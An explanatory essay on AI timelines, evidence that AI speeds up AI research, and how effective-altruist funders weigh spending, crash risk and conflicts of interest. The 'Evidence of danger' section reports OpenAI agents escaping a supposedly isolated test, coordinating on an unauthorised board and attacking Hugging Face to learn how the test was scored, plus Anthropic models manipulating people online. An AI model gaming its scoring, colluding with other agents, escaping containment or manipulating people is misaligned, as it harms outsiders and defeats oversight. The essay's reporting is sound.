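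Part of the gap exists because the forecasts answer different questions. The panel's milestone requires AI to beat nine out of ten professionals in every occupation that mostly doesn't involve physical work, whereas a company could hand over its AI research to AI that was still worse than a good lawyer. The panel's dates also assume that the milestone arrives this century. Timing matters too, because the panel answered in April and May, before OpenAI published its solution to a Millennium Prize problem and before the evidence that led the AI Futures Project to change its forecast. Todd also found that superforecasters had been the slowest of the groups he scored.

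The rest of the disagreement is about feedback. The gap between automating research and automating everything else could last months if AI speeds up the research that produces better AI, or decades if the need for computing power, experiments or contact with the messy real world holds researchers back.

### Is AI speeding up AI research?

The AI Futures Project changed its mind mostly because of an investigation by METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities. METR spent 11 weeks studying research at Anthropic, using internal data and about 15 interviews. It estimated that Anthropic's models were improving about twice as fast as before and guessed that AI was responsible for about 80% of the current acceleration. In August, even the most aggressive version of the AI Futures Project's model had implied less than a 4% chance of an acceleration that large by November. Mowshowitz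 (2026), in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*, found it odd that so many people were surprised, since staff at the companies had been saying for months that their private information looked grim.

Cotra, who now works at METR but had no part in the investigation, thinks a doubling is more dramatic than it sounds. Models improve through more computing power and better methods. Suppose each contributes 1 unit of progress a year and growth in computing power stays the same. To double the total from 2 units to 4, methods have to contribute 3. But finding better methods takes experiments as well as researchers. *AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) uses a simple model in which tripling the rate of discovery with the same computing power takes nine times as much labour (3²). After allowing for the easiest ideas running out sooner, Cotra guesses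 that AI makes researchers about ten times as productive. Anthropic's staff estimate about twelve times. If this compounds, Cotra writes, a naive extrapolation gives superintelligence within a year. In her report six years earlier, she had estimated that even transformative AI was thirty years away.

The arithmetic is very sensitive to the starting figure. *AI Is Speeding Up the Teams Building AI* (Lorica, 2026) notes that METR's estimate ranges from 1.1 to 2.9 depending on how one analyses the tests, and falls to 1.4 when the comparison includes other companies' models. At 1.4, total progress rises from 2 units to 2.8, methods contribute 1.8, and labour needs to be only about 3.2 times as productive. Outsiders can't easily choose between these figures because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026)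 describes as most informative.

Data from other companies point the other way. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, 2026) checked forecasts of the length of task AI can handle against OpenAI's and Google's records of real work inside the companies. Extrapolating from benchmarks suggested that by September the best AI could finish 26.7-hour tasks 80% of the time. That was 133 times OpenAI's internal figure of about 12 minutes and 177 times Google's figure of about 9 minutes. In October, Google DeepMind also reported no significant speed-up in its own progress, although AI wrote most of its production code. At the end of November, however, its chief said that AI's help in building its successors was a major factor in the lab's recent gains.

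These findings are compatible, because AI that often fails at long tasks can still save a researcher weeks if the failures are easy to spot and hundreds of copies can try at once. Anthropic may also be ahead of other companies, as some of Naam's critics suggested, though Naam complains that it has published too little for anyone to check. Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026), in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, add that these abilities are getting harder to measure. There is fairly strong evidence of an acceleration at one company, but much weaker evidence that it will compound into superintelligence next year, because that forecast extends a one-year trend and the best evidence for that trend is secret.

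### Evidence of danger

How soon AI can automate research is a separate question from whether people will be able to control it. Until recently, most evidence about control came from thought experiments and laboratory tests. In July 2026, OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face, a platform where developers share AI models, during a test of their cybersecurity skills. METR found that about 1,200 agents that OpenAI believed to be isolated had exchanged messages on an unauthorised board, and that about 700 of them joined the attack. They seem to have been trying mainly to learn how the test was scored.

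The break-in soon came up in Congress, where Painter (2026), in *Chris Painter's testimony to the U.S. Senate on AI agent incidents*, gave METR's account at a hearing called "Rogue AI". It also worried people inside the industry. Benton (2026), in *Why I left Anthropic's safety team to hold AI companies accountable*, wrote that Anthropic's models had manipulated people on the internet, and that the company had avoided an incident as bad as OpenAI's partly by luck.

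The agents' aim resembles that of the learner Karnofsky described in 2016, which tampers with its reward instead of doing the job. The agents' behaviour is good evidence that agents chasing a score will cooperate, leave their test environment and harm outsiders, but weak evidence that they want lasting power, which an AI takeover would require. Still, in *The Age of Wonders and Terrors*, Aaronson (2026) recalls that twenty years ago his most sceptical colleagues in computer science would have named agents breaking out of containment and working together to hack websites as a reason to panic. He complains that some of them have since moved on to demanding the next sign. Yudkowsky predicted this response in 2017, but he was less right about the companies. *Evidence about risk should be transparent* (Cotra, 2026) notes that OpenAI and Anthropic both reported slowing some of their training to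 improve safety after the incidents.

Over the same months, Anthropic raised its own risk rating for misalignment in high-stakes settings from "very low" to "low", according to *Anthropic's August 2026 Risk Report* (2026), a blogger's reading of the company's report. Jurkovic, Hua and Barnes (2026) assessed that rating for METR in October, in *Review of the "Misalignment in high-stakes settings" section in Anthropic's Risk Report*. Their best guess was that Anthropic was right about its July models, but mainly because those models weren't capable enough to cause a catastrophe, and much less because of safeguards or alignment training.

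Models that are safe because they are weak become less safe as they improve, so faster progress leaves less time to find better grounds for confidence. On automated research, METR's *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026) agrees that the catastrophic risk from the July models was low, but finds it plausible that they had already crossed Anthropic's threshold for an early warning.

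On 24 November Axios reported that many employees of Anthropic and OpenAI no longer believed their companies could safely release their strongest internal models, which had been hard to contain or control in tests. Some thought the problem could be fixed, and others wanted training to stop. OpenAI said new safety requirements could slow its releases, and Anthropic said it might slow down or hold back. These employees have seen systems that outsiders haven't, so their fear is worth taking seriously. But readers can't tell how many there are or what they saw, and someone who thinks a model is unfit for release doesn't necessarily expect it to end the world.

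### A deadline at 10%

When the date is this uncertain, campaigners have to decide which part of the forecast to plan around. In January 2026, Colbourn chose the date by which the forecast probability reaches 10%, rather than the median, and he thought that date had already come. He wanted a global treaty against superintelligence in place by the 10% date. Borrowing an analogy from Stuart Russell, he asked how people would behave if aliens had a 10% chance of landing that year.

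He is right that a median makes a poor deadline, because anyone who plans to finish the treaty by the median date accepts a 50% chance of being too late. The danger can also be near even when the median is distant. Erdil's median is 2040, but he puts the chance of an intelligence explosion before 2029 at about 20%, so on his figures that chance could easily reach 10% by 2027 or 2028.

The number itself was less well supported. Colbourn took it from the lower end of a combined forecast. A commenter, fergusq, pointed out that one of the questions behind that forecast counted a system as AGI if it could imitate a person in conversation, resolve ambiguous pronouns, do well in a school mathematics exam and learn an old video game. A company could train a network to do all four without making it dangerous. Colbourn replied that a single system able to do such different things could do many others,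 including AI research. He conceded that he had left out a step, in which AGI would improve itself into something much more capable before killing people. An estimate of the risk also has to include the probability of that step. Another commenter, Marcus Abramovitch, put both the chance of AGI that year and the chance of doom if it came at no more than 10%, which makes the risk for the year at most 1%. He still considered AI risk among the most important things to work on.

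AGI had not arrived by early December. If someone had started the year evenly split between a 10% and a 1% chance of AGI that year, a full year without it would lower their confidence in the 10% estimate only slightly, from 50% to about 48%.

A more serious objection to the plan is that a slower campaign may be more likely to secure a treaty in time. Suppose, using invented figures, that a hurried campaign has a 2% chance of securing a treaty within a year, while a patient one has a 20% chance within three years. Suppose too that AGI has a 10% chance of arriving in the first year and a 30% chance within three, and that a treaty is useless once AGI arrives. The hurried campaign then has a 1.8% chance of succeeding in time (0.02 × 0.9), and the patient one has a 14% chance (0.2 × 0.7). The patient campaign is far better even though it misses the 10% deadline by two years. The two are equally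 good only if AGI is much nearer, for example 50% likely in the first year and 95% likely within three.

Campaigners can therefore use an early date to judge when they might run out of time, but they still have to work out what they could finish by then. The false-alarm threshold from 2023 leaves the same question open, because the odds can justify a warning even when nobody can carry out the proposed response. For the AI Futures Project, the choice of date now matters little, since its 10% date and its median seem to fall within about a year of each other. For someone who agrees with the panel's experts, the two could be decades apart.

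### What if it is a bubble?

Some effective altruists think that the movement has mistaken an investment boom for the approach of AGI. In a survey of AI researchers, 76% thought that scaling up current approaches was unlikely or very unlikely to produce AGI. A sceptic on the EA Forum argued that investors didn't expect AGI either. The analysts' reports the sceptic had read predicted better office software, online shopping and customer service. On this view, language models impress people because they imitate reasoning, while there has been little progress on the hard problems in fields such as computer vision, and driverless cars are not close to solved. If investment falls, progress that depended on ever larger budgets will slow, and a movement that tied its reputation to AGI will look foolish.

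A respondent answered that a researcher who calls something "unlikely" may still give it a 10% chance, which would be enough to justify devoting a few hundred people and a few hundred million dollars a year to it. Others objected that the same money might reduce the risk of nuclear war, and that some AI safety work could do harm, for example by leading to a law that restricts harmless systems and holds back useful medical research. They also disagreed about what the investment shows. One thought that AI valuable enough to justify such prices would be close to AGI. The sceptic compared it to chess. A computer that can't play well is clearly nowhere near AGI, but one that plays brilliantly may not be near it either, as the thirty years since Deep Blue have shown.

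Events in 2026 have made several of these claims out of date. AI has solved famous open problems in mathematics, which it could not do by just repeating its training material. The claim that it only repeats this material was the main evidence offered for a dead end. Waymo's driverless cars were giving more than half a million rides a week in November, according to Fortune, although California had barred them from freeways. Customers were already paying OpenAI and Anthropic more than forecasters had expected them to be paying by the end of the year.

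The financial part of the argument has held up better. Anthropic reported an operating loss of $567 million for the third quarter and had promised to spend about $895 billion in future years, mostly on computing and infrastructure. OpenAI's annualised revenue had hardly changed in the two months to the end of November, according to The Wall Street Journal. The large economic effects needed to pay for this spending have not appeared. If investors lose patience, companies will build fewer data centres, and forecasts that assume rapid growth in computing power will need later dates.

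A crash would still be weak evidence about whether the technology works. Share prices collapsed in 2000 because investors had paid too much for internet companies, but internet use kept growing. After a similar crash in AI, the companies' models, chips and methods would still exist, and the agents would still tend to attack outsiders to find out how a test works. Researchers would have more time to deal with this tendency, though probably less money.

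## 2022 to 2026: how fast to spend, and whose money it is

A crash in AI shares would also hurt the people who work on AI risk, because much of their funding now depends on the value of AI companies. In October 2022 the movement's AI funders were giving away at most 3% of their money a year. By autumn 2026 the movement's largest funder was on track to nearly triple its AI grants in a year, and Anthropic had sold shares to the public. Effective altruists disagree about how quickly to spend this money, and about whether a movement that relies on it can oppose the companies it comes from.

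### Give now or invest?

A donor who waits can invest the money and give more later, but AGI may arrive first. Suppose invested money grows by a fraction r over the next year, AGI has a probability h of arriving in that time, and donations do no good once it has arrived. If a dollar otherwise does as much good next year as it does today, a dollar held back for a year is worth on average

(1 − h) × (1 + r)

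compared with 1 for a dollar given now. Giving now is therefore better when

h > r / (1 + r)

The threshold is 0.1/1.1, or about 9%, if the money grows by 10% a year, and 33% if it grows by 50%. A donor who thinks AGI has a 15% chance of arriving within the year should therefore give at once if the money would grow by 10%, but wait if it would grow by 50%.

For a donor who owns part of a fast-growing AI company, r should be the growth they expect if AGI does not arrive, because under these assumptions any gains if it does arrive come too late to use. Suppose AGI has a 20% chance of arriving within the year, and AI shares triple if it does and grow by 10% on average if it doesn't. Then r is 10% and the threshold is 9%, which is below the 20% chance of AGI, so the donor should give now. Averaging growth over both cases gives 48% and a threshold of 32%, which wrongly suggests waiting.

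The answer changes again if money is still useful after AGI arrives. In Forethought's *How Philanthropy Might Help Us Reach Better Futures* (2026), a podcast episode, MacAskill and Taylor discuss why donors might pay for AI labour while AI is improving explosively, and how they might spend money after superintelligence exists. Let v be the good that a dollar does then, compared with a dollar today. In the example, a dollar held in AI shares is worth

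0.8 × 1.1 + 0.2 × 3 × v

which is more than 1 if v is above 0.2. AI shares are therefore a poor thing to hold if money becomes useless when AGI arrives, but a good one if it keeps more than a fifth of its value, because they are worth most at the moment the donor wants to spend.

If many newly rich donors start giving next year, the best projects may already have money by then. If a dollar does a third less good as a result, even money that grows 50% while a donor waits only breaks even (1.5 × 2/3 = 1), and any chance of AGI favours giving now. But a dollar may do more good in two years if researchers understand the dangerous systems much better by then.

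### The Cook and Corlouer model

The simple rule treats the decision as all or nothing, while a real funder chooses how much to spend each year. *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* models a funder who makes this choice once a decade. In this model, the funder should spend at most 3% a year if AGI has an even chance of arriving by 2050, and 5% a year if the median arrival date is ten years away. If the median is a century away, the funder should spend nothing for fifty years. These rates are low partly because the model gives some value to money left over after AGI arrives safely. An earlier draft gave it none and recommended spending much more each decade.

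Cook and Corlouer (2022), in *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work*, built a more detailed model in which money is useful only for making AGI go well. They imagined a single funder who controls all the money for AI risk and each year divides it between research, influence and saving. Research includes technical knowledge, skilled researchers and safe AI models. Influence means control over how others develop AGI, whether through personal contacts or new laws. With their main guesses filled in, the model works like this:

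change in money = interest − spending on research − spending on influence

change in research = (spending on research)^0.3 − 3% of existing research

change in influence = (spending on influence)^0.2 × (existing influence)^0.3 × c − 25% of existing influence

Because the exponents are small, spending quickly yields less per dollar. Doubling a year's research spending produces only 1.23 times as much new research, and doubling spending on influence produces 1.15 times as much new influence. Half of any influence is gone in under three years. The factor c measures how much influence a dollar buys. Cook and Corlouer set it at 1 for 2015 and 0.6 for 2022, and expected it to fall eventually to 0.02 as more people competed to influence AI developers.

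Research and influence together make up "preparedness", and the chance that AGI goes well follows an S-shaped curve as preparedness rises. Extra work achieves a lot in the middle of the curve and little at either end. For each year, the model multiplies the chance that AGI would go well by the probability that it arrives that year. It gives later years slightly less weight because another catastrophe might come first, and searches for the spending plan with the highest total. The table gives the recommended average share of the money to spend each year until 2030. AGI arriving in 2022 would have had a 25% chance of going well in the easy case, 10% in the medium case and 4% in the hard case.

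| Difficulty | AGI median 2030 | AGI median 2040 | AGI median 2050 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Easy | 25% | 18% | 15% |
| Medium | 30% | 12% | 10% |
| Hard | 35% | 8% | 5–6.5% |

All of these are above the 1 to 3% that Cook and Corlouer thought the community was spending. But spending too slowly matters much more in some scenarios than in others. The best plan scores 39% higher than spending a steady 4% a year if the median date for AGI is 2030 and the problem is of medium difficulty, but less than 2% higher if the median is 2050 and the problem is hard. The model is therefore a strong argument for haste only for people who already expect AGI soon.

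In the model, a richer funder should also spend a larger share. A funder with enough money to reach the steep part of the curve should spend quickly to get there, while one with less should let its money grow first. Cook and Corlouer assumed the funder had $4 billion, which gave a total score of 0.32, roughly the chance of success. A tenth of the money lowered the score to 0.09, and ten times as much raised it to 0.67. They based the $4 billion on an estimate that people in the movement had $32.3 billion, of which $17 billion belonged to Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the FTX exchange, which collapsed within weeks of publication. By the model's logic, the funders who remained should have spent a smaller share than its original recommendation.

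Cook reran the model at the end of that November with ranges for nearly all the inputs instead of single guesses. The best fixed spending rate was 4 to 6% a year. If the funder could change the rate once, in 2030, the best plan was to spend about 8% a year until then and 6% afterwards. These results are more useful than the figures in the table, since nobody knows how hard the problem is. However, Cook warned that they came from few samples.

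The weakest part of the model is its inputs, about 40 in all, each of which Cook had thought about for at least five minutes, "sometimes no more". Cook and Corlouer think the biggest flaw is that the model doesn't properly account for research that other people pay for. The model also assumes that spending can't delay AGI, so it is no use to a donor who wants to fund a campaign for a pause. And it assumes that an extra dollar is equally easy to use in every year, though funders at the time seemed short of good projects and of people to vet them.

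In a second version of the model, the community builds up skills and trust and then uses them in a burst of direct work. The recommended effort peaks after the most likely date for AGI. Cook and Corlouer explained that the movement would still be growing faster than the probability of AGI was falling. A reader commenting on *The optimal timing of spending on AGI safety work* found this very counterintuitive and asked if it was a reason to reject the model. The result is at least a reason to distrust the assumed growth rate, which starts at 40% a year and levels off at 20%.

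Cook and Corlouer also tested what would happen if the funder learned six months ahead that AGI was coming and could spend a tenth of the money in that time. The score rose by 36%. With a year's notice and a fifth of the money spent, it rose by 56%. A plan for spending quickly is worth preparing if funders might get such a warning, though Yudkowsky argued in 2017 that nobody should expect one.

### The money in 2026

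Open Philanthropy did not set its spending by a formula, and a commenter on the *How do AI timelines affect the urgency of working on AI safety?* model thought the rate depended on whether it could find good projects. Now called Coefficient Giving, it has since found many more. According to its *We're Urgently Scaling Our Work on AI and Biosecurity* (September 2026), it committed $168 million to technical AI safety, security and field-building in 2024 and $351 million in 2025, and was on track for more than $1 billion in 2026. It committed $352 million in August 2026 alone. Its biosecurity grants rose from $30 million in 2024 to more than $150 million in the first part of 2026.

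AI's share of the movement's money is harder to trace, because nobody seems to have kept consistent figures. Cook and Corlouer put Open Philanthropy's spending on AI up to 2022 at $157 million in one place and $243.5 million in another, which is 10 to 16% of the roughly $1.5 billion it spent in all. For 2025, Jacobin's *Effective Altruism Is Increasingly Just Funding Itself* (2026) puts Coefficient Giving's total at about $840 million, of which the $351 million for AI would be about 42%. The categories may differ, but not by enough to explain the increase. By Jacobin's count, nearly $490 million of the 2025 total went to long-term and existential risks, mostly AI, and about $150 million to global health. Compact's *Misanthropic Altruism* reports that six grantmakers aligned with effective altruism together gave $1.25 billion in 2025.

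The head of Coefficient Giving's AI and biosecurity grants gave two reasons for the increase. One was that transformative AI might arrive within a few years, although most of the work would be worth doing even if AI took much longer. The other was that a lot of new money might soon enter the field. Organisations need time to hire and plan, so money they receive today is worth more than money in two years. On this view, funders should spend heavily before the new donors arrive so that there are organisations able to use the new money.

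Coefficient Giving has changed its process to make grants faster. A typical grant now needs approval from only one person besides the grantmaker who investigated it. Coefficient Giving approved an initial $10 million for the mathematician Jacob Tsimerman, for an institute that encourages top mathematicians to work on AI safety, 12 days after the first conversation. The largest AI safety grant so far is $160 million for Resolution, a new organisation led by Geoffrey Irving that will do rigorous, large-scale alignment research. Coefficient Giving also has a team that plans only for the possibility that transformative AI arrives within a few years, while its other AI teams plan for a range of dates.

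Staff time and a shortage of founders still limit how much Coefficient Giving can do. Its *Project Tailwind*, launched in September, is a public call for people to start new organisations. It pays a bounty to anyone who refers a successful founder, employs talent scouts, and holds pitch days and workshops with other organisations. Coefficient Giving wants founders to build institutions for AI like those aviation has, such as certification authorities and accident investigators. It hopes to find some founders at leading AI companies, and thinks many of their staff could do more good by starting their own projects.

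Those staff are also the most likely source of the new money. Anthropic's shares began trading in November at a price that valued the company at around $1.5 trillion, according to Jacobin. If Anthropic's staff gave away shares worth 1% of the company, they would give about $15 billion, as much as Coefficient Giving's AI grants would total over 15 years at the 2026 rate. The valuation does not show how much the staff own, how much they will give or to which causes.

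Alexander Berger, Coefficient Giving's chief executive, expected new AI wealth to add about $40 billion a year to American philanthropy if Anthropic and OpenAI both went public. He compared this to four or five Gates Foundations. Stan (2026), in *AI safety's funding wave is waiting on the AI IPOs*, stresses that the figure comes from a model and that nobody has promised the money. The figure also covers all of philanthropy, and only part would reach effective altruist causes.

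Some AI money is going to the movement's oldest cause. In October Coefficient Giving committed future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments to the Against Malaria Foundation, which distributes bednets. According to the Against Malaria Foundation's *Coefficient Giving commits future equity from its AI and biosecurity investments* (2026), Coefficient Giving's largest grant ever, made in August, is paying for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. A rise in the value of AI companies could therefore pay for bednets as well as safety research, but a fall would leave less money for both.

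### If AI shares crash

Funders discussed this risk during the EA Forum's Funding Strategy Week in late November. Austin Chen, a co-founder of the grants platform Manifund, contributed *Open questions in AI safety grantmaking* (Chen, 2026), a list he had first written for a strategy meeting in October. The first question is how likely Anthropic, OpenAI and other leading developers are to lose most of their value or revenue (perhaps 80%) within two years. One person he consulted had asked Claude and got an estimate of 10%, but would have guessed higher themselves.

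A 10% chance of losing 80% lowers the average value of a fortune by only 8%. But the loss, if it came, would still be serious for an organisation that had hired staff relying on one donor's shares, and many donors would lose money at the same time. Chen suspects that Jaan Tallinn and Dustin Moskovitz, two of the largest individual funders of AI safety, also have much of their wealth in AI, as do company employees and the OpenAI Foundation. The movement had a similar problem in 2022, when more than half the wealth that Cook and Corlouer counted belonged to one man.

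One of the people Chen consulted suggested that the loss might not matter much, because money would be worth less in a world where AI had stalled. But some protest organisers expect money to be worth more to their groups in that situation. They think AI companies will be most vulnerable to public pressure when their finances are weak, and that groups will need money beforehand to take advantage of this. A donor who agrees has reason to hold assets other than AI shares when the crash comes.

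Donors can reduce part of this risk without deciding how fast to give. Someone who sells AI shares and keeps the proceeds in bonds is less exposed to a crash and can still take two years to choose grants. They also give up the chance of a very large gain, so selling makes most sense for donors who think money will be of little use after AGI.

### Money in weeks

Some organisations want the money much sooner. Vael Gates (2026), who founded the grassroots group Humans in Control, argues in *AI safety grassroots work needs funding and volunteers* that the chance to slow AI development will probably not last long, and that money for groups that organise members of the public would be more useful within "weeks, not months". Gates thinks these groups may be the most underfunded part of AI safety relative to their urgency and potential, and that a shortage of money can get them into the habit of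 attempting too little.

The give-now rule alone does not explain why a few weeks would matter. If money grows by 10% a year, it grows by about 0.8% in a month, so a 0.8% chance of missing the opportunity is enough to justify giving a month earlier, but this only applies the same rule to a shorter period. Gates's better argument is that delays add up, because it takes time to move money and more time to turn it into a campaign. Suppose, for illustration, that the chance to slow AI lasts a year, a donation takes two months to arrive, and a group needs another four to hire and train organisers. That leaves six months of campaigning, and a donor who waits two more months reduces it by a third.

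This shows only that a useful campaign should get its money early. Donors still need a way to tell which campaigns are useful, because the groups wrote most of the post's descriptions themselves and nobody independently checked their claims.

An average charitable application takes more than six months, according to Lightcone Commons, a new funding platform from the organisation that runs LessWrong. Some delays come from funders waiting for one another. Business investors want to go first because they get more shares for their money, but donors have a reason to go last because someone else may cover the cost. Lightcone Commons asks donors who like the same project to split the cost in proportion to what each is giving in that round. A donor giving $3 million and another giving $1 million would pay $300,000 and $100,000 towards a $400,000 project. Neither gains by waiting for the other to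 pay, although a donor could still skip the round.

Other funders cut out committees. Manifund uses regranting, in which donors give individuals a budget to grant as they choose. It can complete a grant in days, according to the *AI safety funder bulletin*. *Regranting in 2026 now more than ever* describes a researcher, Rob, who was applying for jobs when a regrantor paid for five weeks of his time to study whether AI systems might be conscious. A year later he founded Eleos AI, which has since raised more than $2 million and carried out welfare evaluations of Claude Opus 4. A six-month process might have come too late for him. But supporters of regranting naturally remember its best results, and a donor would need to know what happened to the other grants to judge the method.

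Small projects may need this kind of funding even when the field as a whole is rich. *We're building grantmaking.ai*, which describes a public database of projects looking for money, predicts that established funders such as Coefficient Giving will absorb much of the new wealth. These funders are good at making large grants to people they already know, but outsiders often cannot tell whether a small project is fully funded or needs $30,000 to keep running for another quarter.

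### When money outruns judgement

The last time the movement had this much new money, it spent some of it badly. In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Nathan Young (2026) suspected that "freewheeling regranting much like 2022" had returned. Leaving the fraud aside, he asked about the decisions of Bankman-Fried's Future Fund and the wider community, and wanted readers to name the most harmful grants. He also wanted a way for people to report concerns about others in the field. Chen replied that AI safety needed a kind of court to hear allegations, since the Centre for Effective Altruism's community health team did not try to play that role and mostly dealt with effective altruism.

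Vetting gets harder as the sums grow. Lightcone Commons points out that there are few reliable signs of a good grant and that applicants learn to imitate them. A founder who wants $50 million has much more reason to exaggerate than a researcher who wants $50,000. Experienced grantmakers can catch some of this, but Coefficient Giving cannot hire them fast enough.

Whether checking is worth the delay depends on how much it improves the choices. Suppose a funder who decides within days picks projects of which 50% succeed, while six months of careful checking would raise that to 60%. If a project does equal good whenever it succeeds before AGI, checking is better unless the chance that AGI arrives during those six months is above about 17%:

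0.6 × (1 − h) < 0.5, so h > 1/6

If checking raises the success rate only to 52%, the threshold falls to about 4%. Many funders will gain about that little from checking a team they already know well, so it makes sense for Coefficient Giving to hurry grants that are clearly above its bar. Checking is worth more if a bad grant does harm, for example by speeding up AI or damaging the field's reputation, rather than just wasting money.

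### Grantmakers outside AI

People who fund other causes have also been preparing for the new money from AI. Some are spending more in 2026 so that a sudden increase will be easier to handle, and others are setting up projects that could grow very large. Chris Conrad, who makes grants for alternatives to meat, approves of this in *Non-AI Grantmakers Should Be Pricing In AGI Timelines More Than We Are* (2026), but thinks these funders have neglected what AI will do to their fields. Conrad gives at least a 50% chance that AGI or similarly transformative AI arrives within one to six years.

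Conrad compares the situation to the 2024 American election. Donald Trump had roughly an even chance of winning, but global health and climate funders mostly had not planned for it, and his administration then dismantled USAID, the American foreign aid agency, and most of a major climate law. Conrad wants funders to ask now what would hold their field back if science suddenly moved much faster. Regulation may then be the main obstacle for meat grown from cells, so work on the rules looks more worthwhile than it did.

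Conrad also suggests looking for projects that would do 10 to 100 times as much good as an ordinary grant if AGI arrived soon. If the chance of that were 25%, a project at the low end of the range would be worth 2.5 ordinary grants on average, even if it did no good otherwise. A funder could reasonably doubt that many projects are that good, because it is easy to imagine enormous benefits in a world nobody has seen. Conrad's other suggestions take little effort: reading about AI, using AI agents to do far more background research on each grant, and getting to know people who work on AI in case everyone has to change course quickly.

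A commenter, Dicentra, found it strange that someone could move so far towards short timelines without considering leaving for AI work. Conrad replied that he had been thinking about it for months. He expected few of his colleagues to switch, because they knew their own fields and AI funders could instead hire people with years of experience in AI nonprofits. He admitted that this might be a form of denial. The organisations that most need grantmakers would probably dispute part of his reply, since a shortage of people who can vet projects slows them down and some of those skills carry over between causes.

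### Can AI money oppose AI companies?

The sharpest criticism of the new wealth is that it will make the movement loyal to the industry. Williams (2026), in *Effective Altruism is Too Tied to the AI Industry to Stop It*, argues that effective altruists have become too close to AI companies and too open to handing the future to AI, and that humanists should take the lead instead. Critics inside the movement say that effective altruism named AI safety a top priority, its members joined AI companies and got rich, and they now give to effective altruist organisations, including some that are supposed to scrutinise those companies. On this account, donations can influence a nonprofit without anyone being corrupt, because staff may hesitate to propose something that would ruin their donors and offend their friends.

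Owning AI shares can make even an entirely honest donor less willing to fund a campaign to slow AI. In an invented example, a foundation holds $10 billion in AI shares and is considering a $50 million campaign for a long pause. The campaign has a 5% chance of succeeding, and success would halve the value of the shares. That is an expected loss of $250 million, which brings the campaign's total cost to $300 million that the foundation could have given away. A foundation with $10 billion in government bonds would lose only the $50 million. The first foundation might still fund the campaign, but to justify the cost it would have to expect six times as much good from it as the second foundation would.

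Stan makes a related point about oversight. Redwood Research, which Coefficient Giving funds, was one of two outside groups that OpenAI brought in after OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face. Coefficient Giving's grantmakers have since recommended giving Redwood more than $70 million over two years. If future funding of this kind depends on the price of AI shares, independent scrutiny will have the most money when AI companies are doing well and may lose it when they are in trouble.

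There is evidence against the charge. Redwood helped investigate one of the industry's most embarrassing failures, and Coefficient Giving is openly trying to hire people away from AI companies to start safety organisations. But OpenAI had invited the investigators in, and most companies can tolerate a safety institute more easily than a ban on their next product. A stricter test would be whether people with large holdings in Anthropic pay for campaigns to stop it from training more powerful models. The shortage of grassroots funding that Gates describes would fit the charge, but it would also fit a sincere belief that such campaigns don't work. One way to tell the difference would be to compare the choices of donors who own AI shares with those of similar donors who don't.

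Jacobin goes further and argues that effective altruism has become a way for a privileged group to fund itself through conferences, fellowships and think tanks. Using the movement's own criteria, it objects that AI safety can hardly be neglected when Anthropic is worth $1.5 trillion, or tractable when nobody has a robust plan for making AI safe. The first objection confuses a company's market value with spending on the problem. Anthropic's valuation reflects the profits investors expect, and very little of that sum will go to safety research. The second assumes that a tractable problem must have a complete solution, but tractability measures how much additional effort would help. Jacobin makes a stronger point when it says that methods such as training models on human feedback have made AI more capable without solving alignment.

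Donors can weaken the conflict of interest by selling their shares, which would bring the cost of the pause campaign in the example back down to $50 million. Selling doesn't, however, remove conflicts that come from friendships, or from family ties such as Karnofsky's marriage to Anthropic's president. Donors can also let other people choose the grants, which Forethought recommends wealthy donors consider for much of their giving. This helps only if those people are willing to fund things the donor's colleagues would hate, and the donor keeps paying when they do.

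## Autumn 2026: a public campaign and the backlash against it

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon resigned from Anthropic and wrote on X that Anthropic and OpenAI were "gambling with our lives". Kanchwala (2026) reported in *Anthropic Whistleblower Jacob Coxon Says He Quit Before Equity Vested* that he left two months before his stock options would have vested. According to MPR News' *Anthropic researcher resigns with warning about the dangers of AI development* (2026), his posts reached more than 100 million people overnight. Effective altruists had argued for years about whether to raise an alarm. Over the next three months, people in and around the movement tried several ways to use this public attention to slow AI development. During the same period, the Trump administration began attacking effective altruism by name.

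### What Coxon said

Coxon was 27 and had spent three years training models, first at OpenAI and then at Anthropic. According to Stanciuc's summary in *An Anthropic researcher quit saying AI labs are gambling with our lives* (2026), he thought the companies' safety work was inadequate for the pressure they were under, though he did not call it fake. In his view, researchers could see the hazards but carried on because they believed a competitor would move faster if they stopped. He also thought private companies should not decide by themselves whether to develop such systems. He left the industry.

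The next day Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, wrote that Coxon was correct. He put the chance that AI kills everyone within the next decade at more than 10%. This is a personal guess, but he leads research meant to reduce that risk. He said Anthropic was trying its best but had no plan yet for aligning superintelligence and was not clearly on track to have one.

One resignation hardly slows a company that can hire a replacement, so Coxon's could reduce the risk only by changing what other people do. Losing his options helped with this because it made his motives harder to question. When AI executives warned about their own products that month, Global News' *Anthropic and OpenAI sound the alarm on AI safety* (2026) raised the question of what they had to gain, whereas Coxon had given up money to speak. His sacrifice is good evidence that he meant what he said, though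 he could still be wrong about the danger.

If no company dares to stop alone, someone has to make them all stop together. Staff at the leading companies had already called on the government to slow automated AI development on 28 July, a week after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had attacked Hugging Face. The signatories of their open letter, "Pacing the Frontier", included Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, according to Fortune (2026). After Coxon's post, the heads of leading AI companies also called for a slowdown, Hiscott and Hendrycks (2026) reported in *AISN #81*. President Trump quickly rejected an international slowdown.

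### Making it a priority for voters

On 25 November Wiblin published a list of seven projects for people who cannot work on AI full time. He thinks the public already agrees with the campaigners. Large majorities in the United States, Europe and Australia believe AI is advancing dangerously fast, but few of them rank it among the most important issues. Politicians fear being blamed for a disaster after ignoring warnings about it. He argues that governments would act if voters cared more and politicians knew it.

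The first three projects are to tell friends, family and colleagues about one's concerns, to post about them on social media, and to write to, call and visit elected representatives. Wiblin wants ordinary people to post because he believes someone is paying for networks of fake accounts that make opposition to AI rules look popular. He thinks people in smaller countries can also help, because if one of their governments declared automated AI research a national emergency, others might find it easier to follow.

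He also explains why a determined American government could stop the race. Only a few thousand people know how to pursue superintelligence, and they need machines worth tens of billions of dollars. Those machines come from a handful of factories and sit in huge buildings at known addresses. If China also saw the danger, a treaty would suit both countries. Otherwise the United States could try technical briefings, concessions, threats and, as a last resort, sabotage.

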